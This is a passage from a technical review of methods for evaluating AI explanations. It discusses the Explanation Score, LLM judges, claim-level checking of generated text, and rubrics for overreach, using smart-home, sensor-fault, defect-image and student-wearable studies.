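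The higher-scoring explanations here were probably more faithful. In a linear classifier that separates two activities, a feature's value times its weight is exactly what the feature contributes to the decision. Bettini and colleagues average the weights over several pairs of activities, so their version is approximate. A single list of importances for all activities describes an individual decision much less accurately. However, we know this from how the two classifiers work and could not have inferred it from the score alone.

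The SVM was bad at recognising "eating" and "setting up table", yet the explanations for both scored well. Bettini and colleagues say the explanations were good on the few occasions when the classifier got these activities right. But their averages also include wrong predictions, and they don't report scores for right and wrong predictions separately.

### Scores for neural networks on MARBLE

Arrotta and colleagues extended the score to neural networks with DeXAR. DeXAR turns sensor data into images in which each row is a state and each column is a second, so a heat map over the image shows the relevance of each state at each second.

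DeXAR explains one short window at a time. If a system classifies activity every 30 seconds, an hour and a half of making lasagne produces 180 separate explanations. *Explaining Human Activities Instances Using Deep Learning Classifiers* (Arrotta, Civitarese and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeXAR++, which merges the heat maps from consecutive windows with the same predicted label into one explanation. At each second, a state's relevance is its highest value in any of the overlapping windows, as long as that value reaches a threshold. Earlier activities can also count as evidence, since people usually wash dishes after eating.

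They tested both versions on MARBLE, a dataset in which 12 people performed 13 activities. The home had pressure mats on the chairs and sensors on drawers and appliances, and each person wore a smartwatch.

The explanations came from LIME, Grad-CAM and Model Prototypes. Grad-CAM uses activations in the network's last layers to work out which parts of an image are important. Model Prototypes needs a specially designed network that learns typical examples of each activity and compares new inputs with them, so it explains a different network from the one LIME and Grad-CAM explain. The two networks were about equally accurate.

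| System | Predictions | Prototypes | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeXAR | All | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| DeXAR | Correct | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| DeXAR | Wrong | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| DeXAR++ | All | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| DeXAR++ | Correct | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| DeXAR++ | Wrong | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Overall, DeXAR++ scores higher than DeXAR with every method, but the scores aren't directly comparable. DeXAR averages over windows, so a long activity counts many times, while DeXAR++ counts each recognised activity once. DeXAR++ also discards activities with too few confident predictions. This removed about 12% of the predictions, more than half of which were wrong.

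Grad-CAM came last in both systems. Arrotta and colleagues link this to earlier findings that methods of its type "often consider features that are not completely relevant for classification". The score can't support this claim about faithfulness, because the network may really rely on odd features.

They also ran a user study on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, recruiting about 600 people but keeping only 121 and discarding the rest as unreliable. Only 44% correctly answered a question that checked whether they understood the study's purpose. Each participant saw 13 recognised activities, with an explanation from each method, and rated every explanation from 1 to 5. Prototypes again did best and Grad-CAM worst.

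Arrotta and colleagues conclude that the score correctly estimated how users would perceive the explanations. This result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. Three methods can be ranked in only six ways, so a score unrelated to users' opinions would match their ranking one time in six. The study also left out wrong predictions, so it doesn't show whether the score matches users' opinions of explanations for those.

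### Do lower scores on errors support the metric?

Arrotta and colleagues report that explanations of wrong predictions scored lower than explanations of correct ones, and write that "these results confirm the quality of the considered metric". DeXAR with Grad-CAM is an exception in their table, scoring 0.67 on wrong predictions and 0.64 on correct ones, but the pattern holds for DeXAR++ with all three methods.

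The score compares the evidence with the *predicted* label, not the true one, so the explanation of a wrong prediction can score high if its evidence fits that prediction. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* gives examples of DeXAR's mistakes on the same dataset. In one, a person was eating and DeXAR output "clearing table". Its explanation cited repeated hand gestures, sitting on a dining room chair and being in the dining room. If the ontology accepts only the gestures and the room as evidence of clearing a table, and all three states are equally relevant, this explanation scores 0.67. In another, a person was preparing a hot meal and DeXAR output "taking medicines", citing someone being on the living room couch with the television on. This explanation would probably score close to 0.

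The average score for wrong predictions depends heavily on which activities the classifier confuses. It should usually be lower than the average for correct predictions, because what happens in a home tends to fit what the person is actually doing. A baseline that cites recorded states at random would show the same drop, even though it chooses them without using the classifier. The drop is therefore some evidence that the ontology distinguishes between activities, but not that the explanations describe the network.

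LIME and Grad-CAM make this easier to see because they explained the same network in this experiment, and therefore the same mistakes. LIME scored higher than Grad-CAM on correct predictions (0.88 to 0.81) but much lower on wrong ones (0.60 to 0.78). The network may have made its mistakes by relying on evidence that didn't fit the predicted label, in which case LIME explained them more accurately and received the lower score for it. Or the network may have relied on evidence that did fit the wrong label, in which case Grad-CAM was more accurate. The scores are consistent with both possibilities.

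Arrotta and colleagues count an activity as correctly recognised when 90% of its windows have the right label. If the table uses this definition, as its averages suggest, an activity with 85% of its windows labelled correctly counts as wrong. This may partly explain why Prototypes still scored 0.91 on errors.

### The effect of the relevance threshold

DeXAR++ drops any state whose relevance is below a threshold, and the choice of threshold changes the score. Arrotta and colleagues report ten settings for Prototypes, including these:

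| Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.84 | −0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.91 | +0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.91 | +0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.91 | −0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.91 | −0.09 |

A low threshold lets in noise, and a high one leaves too little in the heat map to explain the activity. An explanation with nothing left scores 0, which lowers the average.

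The headline scores for Prototypes match the row for a threshold of 0.5, where the overall score peaks at 0.96. With no threshold, the overall score is only 0.81, below LIME's headline score of 0.85. The paper has no similar table for LIME or Grad-CAM, so we don't know how much of the gap between the methods comes from the choice of threshold. It would be safer to choose each method's threshold on separate data and then report the scores on the test data.

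The table also weakens the argument about errors. Higher scores for correct predictions are supposed to confirm the metric, but they appear at only five of the ten settings. Wrong predictions score higher at 0.0, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and the two tie at 0.7.

### A language model in place of the ontology

In 2024, the three researchers who had introduced the Explanation Score proposed a replacement. Fiori and colleagues describe the ontology as rigid and laborious to build, and doubt that it can be complete or scale to new homes. A home with 33 sensors and 10 activities needs 330 yes-or-no decisions, one for each sensor and activity pair, even without considering groups of states or earlier activities.

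*ContextGPT* (2024) raises the same objection in activity recognition, where some classifiers also rely on ontologies. It takes common-sense knowledge from a large language model instead, and reports similar and sometimes better recognition rates "with a fraction of the effort". This suggests that language models contain roughly the same knowledge as the ontologies, though recognising activities is a different task from grading explanations.

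Fiori and colleagues used a large language model (LLM) as the judge. For each window, it received the predicted activity and the explanations from the competing methods. One kind of prompt asked the judge to choose the best explanation, whose method earned one point while the others got none. The other asked it to score every explanation from 1 to 5. Both prompts stated the length of the window and told the judge to answer as a non-expert would and to reason step by step. They also included a criterion based on the Explanation Score, which kept the idea behind the ontology without using its entries.

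The test reused the explanations and ratings from DeXAR's user surveys, which covered 34 windows and 84 people for MARBLE, and 27 windows and 63 people for the Milan home. The judges were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, which are now old models. Both ranked Prototypes first, LIME second and Grad-CAM last on both datasets, matching the surveys. GPT-4 Turbo came closer to the users' relative ratings. The least convincing result came from GPT-3.5 with the 1-to-5 prompt on MARBLE, where Prototypes beat LIME by only 1%.

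These are the same three methods as before, so a match is again weak evidence. Fiori and colleagues also compare average scores per method, but they don't report how often the judge and the users preferred the same explanation for the same window, which would be a much tougher test. They acknowledge the narrower limitation that the judge assessed only whether an explanation fits common sense about the predicted activity.

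*GNN-XAR* then used the judge to compare explanations from a new graph-based network with those from DeXAR using LIME, on 30 random windows per activity. The judge preferred the new system's explanations 80% of the time for the Milan home and 69% for Aruba.

The paper includes one of these comparisons, for "leaving home". Both explanations cited the front door and the area between the dining room and the hall. The new system's explanation added that Bob, the resident, had approached that area several times and then the front door. The judge chose this explanation partly because the repeated movements suggested someone "gathering belongings or checking for keys before exiting".

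If an ontology accepted both places as evidence of leaving home, both explanations would score 1. The judge could use the order of events, which is an improvement because reaching the front door last is better evidence of leaving than having been near it. But the judge made up the belongings and the keys, which no sensor had recorded.

The judge doesn't always favour explanations that describe movement. For "sleep" in Aruba, it preferred DeXAR's explanations. The *GNN-XAR* paper suggests that small movements in bed set off several bedroom sensors, and that the new system described this as though the person were walking around.

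### What is lost without written rules

When the television lowers an explanation's score, a critic can find the entry responsible, argue that it is wrong, and recalculate the results. With an LLM judge, the critic has only the judge's written reasoning. That reasoning is itself a model's explanation of its own output, so it raises the same question about faithfulness that the grading was supposed to help answer.

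The scores may also lack an absolute scale, so a method that wins 80% of its comparisons may still produce poor explanations if its rival's are worse. The results are harder to reproduce because a company can change or withdraw the judge model, while a published ontology stays the same. Testers also can't calculate a chance baseline by counting entries, although they could estimate one by giving the judge random explanations.

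The judge's grade can also depend on wording, which the Explanation Score ignores. In another mistake printed in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes*, DeXAR labeled a person watching television as "taking medicines". Its explanation cited hand gestures and presence in the dining room. A language model, given the same evidence, wrote that the person was probably handling "a medicine bottle or a pill". Both explanations cite the same states with the same relevance, so they would get the same Explanation Score, but a judge that reads the sentences might well prefer the one that mentions a pill.

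For that 2025 paper, the group went back to asking people, recruiting 366 and keeping 247. They mention that an LLM judge can give results very close to a survey's, but don't say why they chose people instead. The choice was probably wise, because language models had written many of the explanations.

If a language model drafted the ontology instead and people corrected it, the original formula could still be used to calculate the score, and people could still inspect every entry. Explanations would get no credit for the order of events, because the formula treats an explanation as a list of states.

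## Checking generated text against the recorded data

The Explanation Score takes a list of sensor states. A language model that writes its own explanation produces a paragraph, so a grader has to work out what the paragraph claims before checking it. Grounding also becomes a problem, because no template limits the text to readings copied from the log.

### Splitting a sentence into claims

Suppose a language model explains a "bathing" prediction like this: "The resident fetched a towel from the closet at 15:23 and spent ten minutes in the shower area, so he was having a bath." In the log, the closet sensor fires at 15:23 and the shower sensor is active from 15:24 to 15:30.

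| Claim | What could settle it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The resident was at the closet at 15:23 | Closet sensor | Supported |
| The resident took a towel | Nothing in the log | Can't be checked |
| The resident was in the shower area for ten minutes | Shower sensor | Contradicted (six minutes) |
| These movements mean he was bathing | A rule about bathing | Inference |

If a grader treats the closet and the towel as one claim, the closet sensor may seem to confirm both. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that its system repeatedly made this error, marking multi-part statements as supported when the evidence covered only some of the parts.

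Each claim also has to make sense on its own. *CREDENCE* (2026) uses the example of a sentence saying that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and received the Nobel Prize in 1921. Splitting it at "and" leaves a second claim about an unnamed "he", so a program flags the pronoun and replaces it with the name. The annotators in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) gave each fact its own timestamp rather than every timestamp in the sentence. Even with a list of facts drafted by a language model, they needed about 36 seconds per sentence and another 48 seconds to settle disagreements. That is too slow for thousands of explanations, so most systems automate the splitting.

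Interpretations are harder to check. *SciLens* (2026), which checks scientific claims against tables, separates central claims from background ones such as mechanisms and interpretations. The table must support the central claims, but it only has to avoid contradicting the background ones. This is reasonable for a table of results, but in an explanation the interpretation is often the main point, and most interpretations would pass without any support from the data.

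After splitting the text, a grader can calculate its precision and completeness. Precision is the share of checkable claims that the records support, which is one out of two here. Completeness is the share of the relevant evidence that the text mentions. Precision is easy to inflate with true but trivial claims, such as "the shower is in the bathroom". Completeness requires a list of what the text should have mentioned, which could come from a rule set or an attribution method. *NEURON* (2026), a clinical system, uses SHAP and reports that its narratives covered 94.2% of the total SHAP contribution. In the earlier "cooking" example, the fridge, stove and television had relevances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. A text that mentioned only the fridge would cover 0.9 / 2.0, or 45%, although its Explanation Score would be 1.

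### Six rules for explaining a sensor fault

When the reading from a water tank looks wrong, the level may really have changed, the sensor may be failing, or software may have corrupted the value on its way to the screen. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026) uses a set of fixed detectors to choose one of these three causes or return "undetermined". A language model then explains the decision in two or three sentences.

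The language model receives the decided cause, the detectors that fired, the measurements behind the decision, the sensor's range, and the times. It also receives eight possible next checks for the operator, two for each of the four decisions. It must reply with a cause, an explanation, and a next check. The operator sees the reply only if it satisfies six rules.

| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
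| Format | The reply is one JSON object with the three text fields |
| Cause | The stated cause is the one the detectors decided |
| Numbers | Every number in the explanation matches a number in the facts, allowing for rounding |
| Next check | The recommended check is one of the two for the decided cause |
| No contradiction | No sentence asserts another cause, according to a list of phrases |
| Length | The explanation has at most 80 words |

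The rule for numbers accepts a written number x with d decimal places if the facts contain some number a such that

|x − a| ≤ ½ · 10^(−d).

Suppose the facts list a level change of 7.43σ, where σ is the sensor's normal noise. A value of 7.4 in the explanation passes because it differs by 0.03, and the limit for one decimal place is 0.05. A value of 7.5 differs by 0.07, so it fails unless another number in the facts is close enough to it. The limit for whole numbers is 0.5, so "7" matches any number in the facts from 6.5 to 7.5, even if that number is a time or the end of a range.

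If a reply breaks any rule, or the language model returns no reply, the operator gets a fixed template that always follows the rules. Every text the operator reads therefore follows the rules, even if someone later installs a different language model.

Klymenko tested the system on 260 simulated incidents, 20 for each of 13 types of fault. Four language models each explained every incident, and one did so twice, once in each of two software frameworks.

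| Language model | Accepted | Accepted texts that quote a measurement | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 260 of 260 | 14% | 11 words |
| qwen2.5:7b (two runs) | 520 of 520 | 15% | 14 words |
| mistral:7b | 256 of 260 | 45% | 27 words |
| qwen2.5:32b | 260 of 260 | 65% | 30 words |

Of the 1,300 explanations, 1,296 passed. The other four lacked a closing brace, so none failed the five rules about content and length. The prompt gave the language models these rules, which are easy to follow. Because nearly every explanation passed, passing barely helps identify which ones are good.

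### What the six rules let through

Klymenko rated 50 of the accepted explanations, ten from each run, and judged 46 faithful to the decision and its evidence. Nobody else rated them, and Klymenko had also built the system. Even if every rating is right, the sample is small enough that the true share of faithful explanations could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 98%.

All four failures came from qwen2.5:7b, which supplied 20 of the 50 explanations. A fifth of its sampled explanations therefore misdescribed the evidence, although the rules had accepted everything it wrote. Three described a sensor that had become noisier as one with a constant error ("bias"), and the fourth described a sudden jump as "bias or drift". All four correctly identified the cause as a failing instrument, which is all the rules check, but named the wrong kind of failure.

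**An explanation can use a number from the data to describe the wrong thing.** Two explanations stated that a sensor had been stuck for 40 seconds. The facts did contain 40 seconds, but as the time between the first alarm and the decision. The detectors always wait 40 samples before deciding, and the simulation has one sample per second, so this interval is always 40 seconds, however long the sensor was stuck.

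Klymenko noted this problem but did not count those two explanations as unfaithful. Klymenko treated eight others the same way: seven that named one kind of data corruption when the evidence listed three alternatives, and one that called an "undetermined" decision a sensor issue. A stricter rater who failed all ten would have counted 36 of the 50 explanations as faithful instead of 46.

**An explanation can pass without citing anything.** llama3.2 wrote, "The measured quantity itself changed, indicating a problem with the process." The sentence contains no numbers, so the rule for numbers cannot reject it. The same sentence would pass for every incident that the detectors attributed to a process change. Eight of the ten sampled explanations from llama3.2 were like this. A program given only the decided cause could print one stock sentence for each cause and pass all six rules every time.

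Klymenko could add a seventh rule requiring at least one measurement. By the published counts, only 398 of the 1,300 explanations (31%) would then pass. The rule would probably encourage language models to insert numbers just to satisfy it, and some of those numbers would be in the wrong role.

**The explanation repeats the decision even when the decision is wrong.** The detectors gave the wrong cause, or none, in 26 of the 260 incidents, and every accepted explanation of those incidents repeated their answer. *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (Klymenko, 2026) shows why some of these errors are unavoidable. If a sensor's error grows slowly, its readings look exactly like those of a sound sensor in a tank that is slowly filling, so no test on that one series of readings can separate the two. In the full benchmark, the detectors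 flagged 207 such drifts but attributed only two to the instrument and 176 to a process change. Adding a second sensor that measured the rate of change raised the correct share to 93%. Twenty of the 26 errors in the explanation study were on instrument faults, and the sample included 20 drifts, so drifts probably account for nearly all of the instrument-fault errors.

Letting the language models overrule the detectors would make the diagnoses less accurate. Given the same evidence without the detectors' verdict, the models found the true cause in 47% to 59% of incidents, compared with 90% for the detectors.

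Jacovi and Goldberg's point about mistakes implies that an explanation of the detectors should repeat their wrong cause. But an operator who reads that "the measured quantity itself changed" will take this as a statement about the tank, with nothing in the fluent wording to suggest that the sensor might be drifting.

This system has an important advantage over the smart-home classifiers because it logs the evidence for each decision, which a neural network does not do. Its detectors follow a published table of conditions, and the first condition that matches determines the cause. The log contains the evidence for the conditions that matched, so an explanation that reports it correctly is also close to a faithful account of the decision. The explanation could still emphasize a condition that matched but came too late in the table to affect the result.

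### Tying each number to a role

The 40-second error would be easier to catch if a grader extracted what each number is supposed to describe. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) does this for explanations that put SHAP scores into words. A language model extracts each feature's importance rank, direction of influence, and value from the text. A simple program then compares these entries with the SHAP table.

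In one example, a text about a student contains three errors, all of which the program reports. The text has the student going out 5 times when the table lists 4, describes the influence of weekend drinking as positive when its SHAP value is negative, and swaps the ranks of going out and past failures. A rule that accepted any number found in the facts would miss the first error if a 5 appeared elsewhere in the table, and would miss the other two regardless.

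The method still allows vagueness, because if the text doesn't give a feature's value, the entry stays empty and can't be wrong. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) adds a measure of how well the text covers the features. It tests narratives about people whom a model had turned down for credit, jobs or education. Language models wrote plausible but false statements about some feature values, and those values were more common in some social groups, which therefore received less accurate explanations. Coverage also differed between groups when the prompt disclosed a protected attribute such as sex. Omissions can therefore leave some people with less information for contesting a decision, even when every sentence they receive is true.

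He and Martens call agreement with the SHAP table "faithfulness", and say that this assumes SHAP is itself faithful to the model.

### Checking claims about a defect in an image

*AnomalyJev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checks explanations of product photographs. A model classifies the product in each photo as defective or not and describes the type and location of any defect. The datasets have no reference explanations, but they record whether each product is defective, the type of defect, and which pixels it covers.

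A small language model first extracts claims from the text by answering 15 fixed questions, such as which type of defect the text claims and whether it places the defect at the top left. The model isn't given the photo or the correct answers, so it can't use them to interpret a vague sentence. A program then compares the extracted claims with the dataset's records. It divides the photo into a 3×3 grid and accepts a location if the defect touches any cell the text names. "Along the top" covers three cells, so it is more likely to be accepted than "top left".

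Extraction can go wrong before any checking starts. In the training texts for an early version of the extractor, every text that claimed a defect also named its type. The extractor then reported a type for every answer that gave none. Training on texts without details raised its accuracy on such answers from 0% to 83%.

Let v be 1 if the text is right about whether the product is defective, and 0 otherwise. For most defective products, the two scores are:

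Faithfulness = v × (1 if no stated detail is wrong, 0.5 if one is wrong, 0.25 if both are wrong)

Completeness = v × (0.5 + 0.25 for a correct type + 0.25 for a correct location)

Take a hazelnut with a cut at the top left:

| Explanation | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, a cut at the top left" | 1 | 1 |
| "Yes, there is a defect" | 1 | 0.5 |
| "Yes, a crack at the top left" | 0.5 | 0.75 |
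| "Yes, a crack at the bottom right" | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "No defect" | 0 | 0 |

An explanation that says only "there is a defect" gets full marks for faithfulness because it states no detail that could be wrong. It loses marks for completeness, so Wang and colleagues are right to report both scores. AnomalyGPT, a model built for this task, came first on faithfulness across 11,586 explanations, largely because its stock phrases rarely include details the program can check. It often states the number of defects, but the program doesn't check that number.

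"Faithfulness" here means that an explanation matches the image as the dataset's annotators recorded it, not that it reflects the model's reasons. Suppose a model calls a sound hazelnut defective because of a reflection at the lower left, and its explanation reports a bright mark there. The explanation may accurately describe why the model gave that verdict, but it scores 0 because the verdict is wrong. Another model might recognise cut hazelnuts by the lighting in the photo and still score 1 for correctly reporting "a cut at the top left".

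Two of Wang's team rated 440 explanations for faithfulness and half of them for completeness. Spearman's correlation, which compares how two sets of scores rank the same items, was 0.940 between the program's faithfulness score and the raters' average, and 0.877 for completeness. Wang and colleagues then changed the weights:

| Faithfulness for no, one and two wrong details | Correlation with raters |
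|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0.25 (default) | 0.940 |
| 1, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.940 |
| 1, 0.75, 0.5 | 0.940 |
| 1, 0.25, 0 | 0.901 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.773 |

The first three rows had to be identical because Spearman's correlation depends only on the order of the scores. Agreement falls only when the weights merge levels, for example by scoring two wrong details 0, the same as a wrong verdict. Moving some weight from location to type gives 0.872, and moving it the other way gives 0.868. Dropping location gives 0.747, and dropping type gives 0.768.

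So the ratings support counting both details, but we can't use them to decide whether one error should lower the score by 0.5 or 0.25. That choice affects comparisons of models' average scores. Suppose half of model A's explanations are perfect and half have two wrong details, while all of model B's have one. A leads by 0.625 to 0.5 with the default weights, but the two tie at 0.75 with weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5 for zero, one and two errors.

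The correlation of 0.940 also makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the raters' instructions resemble the program's formula, with the lowest mark for any wrong verdict and deductions for a wrong type or location. A score based only on the verdict reaches 0.871. For products with physical damage, where the details matter most, the correlation is 0.715.

### Matching a reference that a language model wrote

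None of these methods checks how a text gets from its evidence to its conclusion. In *TRACE-TS*, Rastogi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) try to do this for activities recorded by phones and other wearable sensors. They trained a language model to name an activity and give a structured argument for it. The argument begins with observations, each describing what one sensor did during part of the recording, such as a sharp peak in vertical acceleration near the start. Inferences combine several observations and list the ones they rely on. A short synthesis connects the inferences to the activity.

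The Semantic Node Match metric compares the model's argument with a reference argument. A pair of observations scores 0 if they cite different sensor channels. If they cite the same channel, an LLM judge decides whether their descriptions mean the same thing. An algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total score, and the metric uses that total to calculate an F1 score, which combines precision and completeness. For example, if the reference has five observations, the model writes four, and two match, precision is 2/4, completeness is 2/5, and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.4), or 0.44. Inferences get an F1 score in the same way, and the judge compares the two syntheses directly.

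The reference comes from another language model. Rastogi and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the same data, then combined SHAP with Integrated Gradients, another attribution method, to find the sensor regions that mattered most to it. They gave these regions and the activity label to a large language model and asked it to write the argument.

The prompt printed in the paper contains no sensor readings. It lists the channel, time and importance of each region, and the large language model must describe what the sensor did there. Any statement that the signal peaked or stayed flat is therefore a guess based on the label and the importance scores. A matching description may mean only that two language models associate the same signal pattern with a label such as "standing".

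A match shows that the model reproduces the kind of argument it was trained to write, but not that it relied on the cited sensors, because the attributions describe a different classifier. A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the argument is worse. Someone who is walking moves both legs, so an argument that cites the left ankle could be as good as a reference that cites the right. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge this and call the metric a diagnostic rather than a verification of faithfulness.

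The evidence offered for the metric is that it separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. Averaged over four judges, 89% of syntheses matched the reference when the predicted activity was right, and 15% when it was wrong. But the reference is an argument for a particular activity, so an argument for another activity will differ from it, and a metric that compared only the two activity labels would separate the cases perfectly.

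A second experiment kept the wording of the references but replaced the cited channels and the links between steps with wrong ones. The inference score fell from 39% to 15% and the synthesis score from 76% to 4%, but the observation score stayed at about 22%. It should have fallen sharply too, because it is the score that explicitly requires the channels to match. The paper doesn't explain this result, so it is unclear how much the observation score depends on citing the right sensor.

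In the most informative experiment for faithfulness, the attributions were shuffled before the training arguments were generated. The resulting model learned to cite more or less arbitrary sensor regions, and its observation score fell from 21% to 9%. Yet it still classified 82.2% of activities correctly, compared with 84.4% for the original and 82.6% for a version that used only SHAP. Evidently a model can classify well while citing regions that have little to do with how it classifies.

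Five experts who looked at the signals gave the original model's arguments an average of 4.15 out of 5 for grounding, so many of its observations must at least be consistent with the data.

### Which errors each check catches

| Check | Invented facts | Wrong roles | Omissions | Unsupported inferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klymenko's six rules | Numbers only | No | No | Only a wrong cause or next check |
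| Rank, direction and value against SHAP | Wrong feature values | Yes, for each feature | Only with a coverage measure | No |
| AnomalyJev | Wrong verdict, type or location | Only a wrong location | Yes, through completeness | No |
| Semantic Node Match | If the reference lacks them | Wrong sensor, in principle | If the reference includes them | If the reference lacks them |

A language model could replace these programs and judge the text directly. In *TSQueryBench*, Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues (2026) gave LLM judges the raw measurements along with each explanation. This would extend the check to claims that nobody had listed in advance, if the judge is reliable.

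Unsupported inferences are the hardest to catch because they often contain no false reading. Wang and colleagues told their raters not to penalise speculation about what a defect might cause, such as a short circuit. The towel in the "bathing" explanation is similar. The closet sensor fired at the stated time, and nothing in the log contradicts the mention of a towel. To fail that claim, a grader needs a rubric item on whether the text goes beyond what the sensors could have recorded.

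## Grading with rubrics for claims that exceed the data

Inventing a cause can do more harm than inventing a towel. Suppose a student's phone records very little activity one Tuesday, and a language model explains that she moved less because she was stressed. The day and the activity level are right, but checking the explanation against a list of expected sensors can't settle whether stress was the cause, because nothing on the phone measures stress. The records don't contradict the claim either, so a search for false statements would miss it.

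In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call it "epistemic overreach" when an explanation implies more than the evidence can justify. They measured it with a rubric, a fixed set of questions (rubric items) that a grader asks about every explanation.

### 14,922 explanations of unusual days

Zhu and colleagues used phone and wearable records of US college students from three collections: 45 students from StudentLife, 237 from GLOBEM and 150 from CollegeExperience. They counted a day as anomalous if a student's activity, sleep or mood was at least one standard deviation below that student's own recent average. This threshold is low enough that, if daily values followed a normal distribution, about 16% of days would qualify, or roughly one a week. Many of these days may have had no special cause, yet every prompt asked what may have contributed to them.

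The sample contained 829 anomalous days. For each one, a language model received records from that day and the two days before it, at one of three levels of evidence.

| Level | What the model received |
|---|---|
| E1 | Activity, sleep, and self-reported mood where available |
| E2 | E1 plus signals such as conversations, calls and phone use |
| E3 | E2 plus context such as location, term dates, or class deadlines |

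The "open" prompt asked for an explanation and gave mild reminders, such as to flag weak evidence. The "bounded" prompt strictly required the model to use only the listed evidence, propose no cause it couldn't trace to the data, acknowledge gaps, hedge when evidence was weak, and respect the order of events. Three small models wrote the explanations: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano. With three levels, two prompts and three models, the 829 days produced 14,922 explanations.

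### Sixteen questions and one graded explanation

To write the rubric, Zhu and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen explanations alongside the underlying records and noted how the explanations went beyond the evidence. They grouped these faults into five dimensions and refined them using earlier work on the limits of sensor data. The final rubric has 16 yes/no items, where "yes" means the fault is present. The score is the share of items marked "yes", so 0 is the best score.

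Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded all the explanations. Two team members also graded 100 by hand and agreed on whether there was any overreach in 75% of them.

In one published case, student "u32" had a low activity score of 0.031 on 21 April 2013 and slept for 13.86 hours, more than usual. Llama explained the day from E2 evidence under the bounded prompt. Zhu and colleagues summarise the explanation instead of printing it in full. It covered both observations and included a caveat that the reason could not be determined conclusively, but then offered interpretations.

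| Dimension | Does the explanation… | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | name a cause that the evidence doesn't support? | Yes |
| | treat an association as a cause? | No |
| | introduce a mechanism that the evidence can't show? | No |
| Missing context | fail to acknowledge relevant gaps in the evidence? | No |
| | treat missing evidence as a sign that all was normal? | No |
| | assume context that nobody provided? | Yes |
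| Confidence | present speculation as clear, likely or established? | Yes |
| | fail to hedge when the evidence is weak? | No |
| | draw a broad conclusion about the person from a few days? | Yes |
| Temporal inference | put events in the wrong order? | No |
| | move evidence to the wrong time? | No |
| | blame the anomaly on a later event? | No |
| | describe a cause and effect whose timing is inconsistent? | No |
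| Diagnostic inference | infer a condition or health problem? | Yes |
| | infer a psychological state? | No |
| | present the day as a serious problem without support? | No |

Five of the 16 items are marked, so the score is 5/16, or about 0.31.

The "no" for hedging fits the statement that the reason could not be determined. The "yes" for presenting speculation as likely is harder to reconcile with that statement, although a later sentence may have been worded more confidently. The judge marked a condition but not a psychological state, so the explanation probably suggested something like illness, not stress. If it did, that one suggestion could account for three of the five marks: the unsupported cause, the assumed context and the condition.

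### What the models got wrong

Each cell below gives the average score under the open prompt, then under the bounded one.

| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |
| All three | 0.168 → 0.098 | 0.139 → 0.083 | 0.142 → 0.090 |

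An average of 0.168 means that the judge marked about 2.7 items per explanation. Most of the marks concerned causes and confidence. The models usually described the day correctly and then added a reason for it. Under the open prompt, the judge marked 39% of the causal items in StudentLife, 30% in GLOBEM and 33% in CollegeExperience. In StudentLife, the three causal items make up about 44% of the total score. The judge marked 23% to 26% of the confidence items and 17% to 22% of the diagnostic items. Few marks were for missing context, and almost none were for timing errors.

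The bounded prompt lowered GPT-5-nano's scores by about 60%, Llama's by 23% to 46%, and Qwen's by only 6% to 18%. Its rules closely match the rubric, so part of the improvement only shows that a model can follow instructions the grader will check. One rule is looser than the rubric, because it allows a causal claim as long as the supposed cause and effect both appear in the data. A model could follow that rule and still blame u32's low activity on the long sleep, since the records contain both, but under the rubric this would count as treating an association as a cause.

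**More evidence did not reliably raise scores.** From E1 to E3, the average score under the open prompt barely changed in StudentLife (0.170 to 0.168) but fell in GLOBEM (0.164 to 0.125) and CollegeExperience (0.165 to 0.102). Most of the fall came from Llama, whose scores dropped from 0.123 to 0.016 in GLOBEM and from 0.131 to 0.016 in CollegeExperience. GPT-5-nano's scores rose slightly in all three datasets.

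Zhu and colleagues argue that the riskiest evidence is detailed enough to suggest an explanation but not to establish it. StudentLife, for example, includes each student's classes and deadlines. A deadline on Wednesday makes stress on Tuesday more plausible, but the records show only that the deadline existed. None of the three levels records why a student did anything, so moving from E1 to E3 mostly adds details to guess from.

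### One fault, several marks

A grader could reasonably mark the sentence "She moved less because she was stressed" for an unsupported cause, overstated certainty, insufficient hedging and an inferred psychological state. This one claim would account for four of the 16 items, or 0.25. An explanation that treats a day of missing call data as a day without calls might be marked on only one item, although this is a separate and possibly worse mistake.

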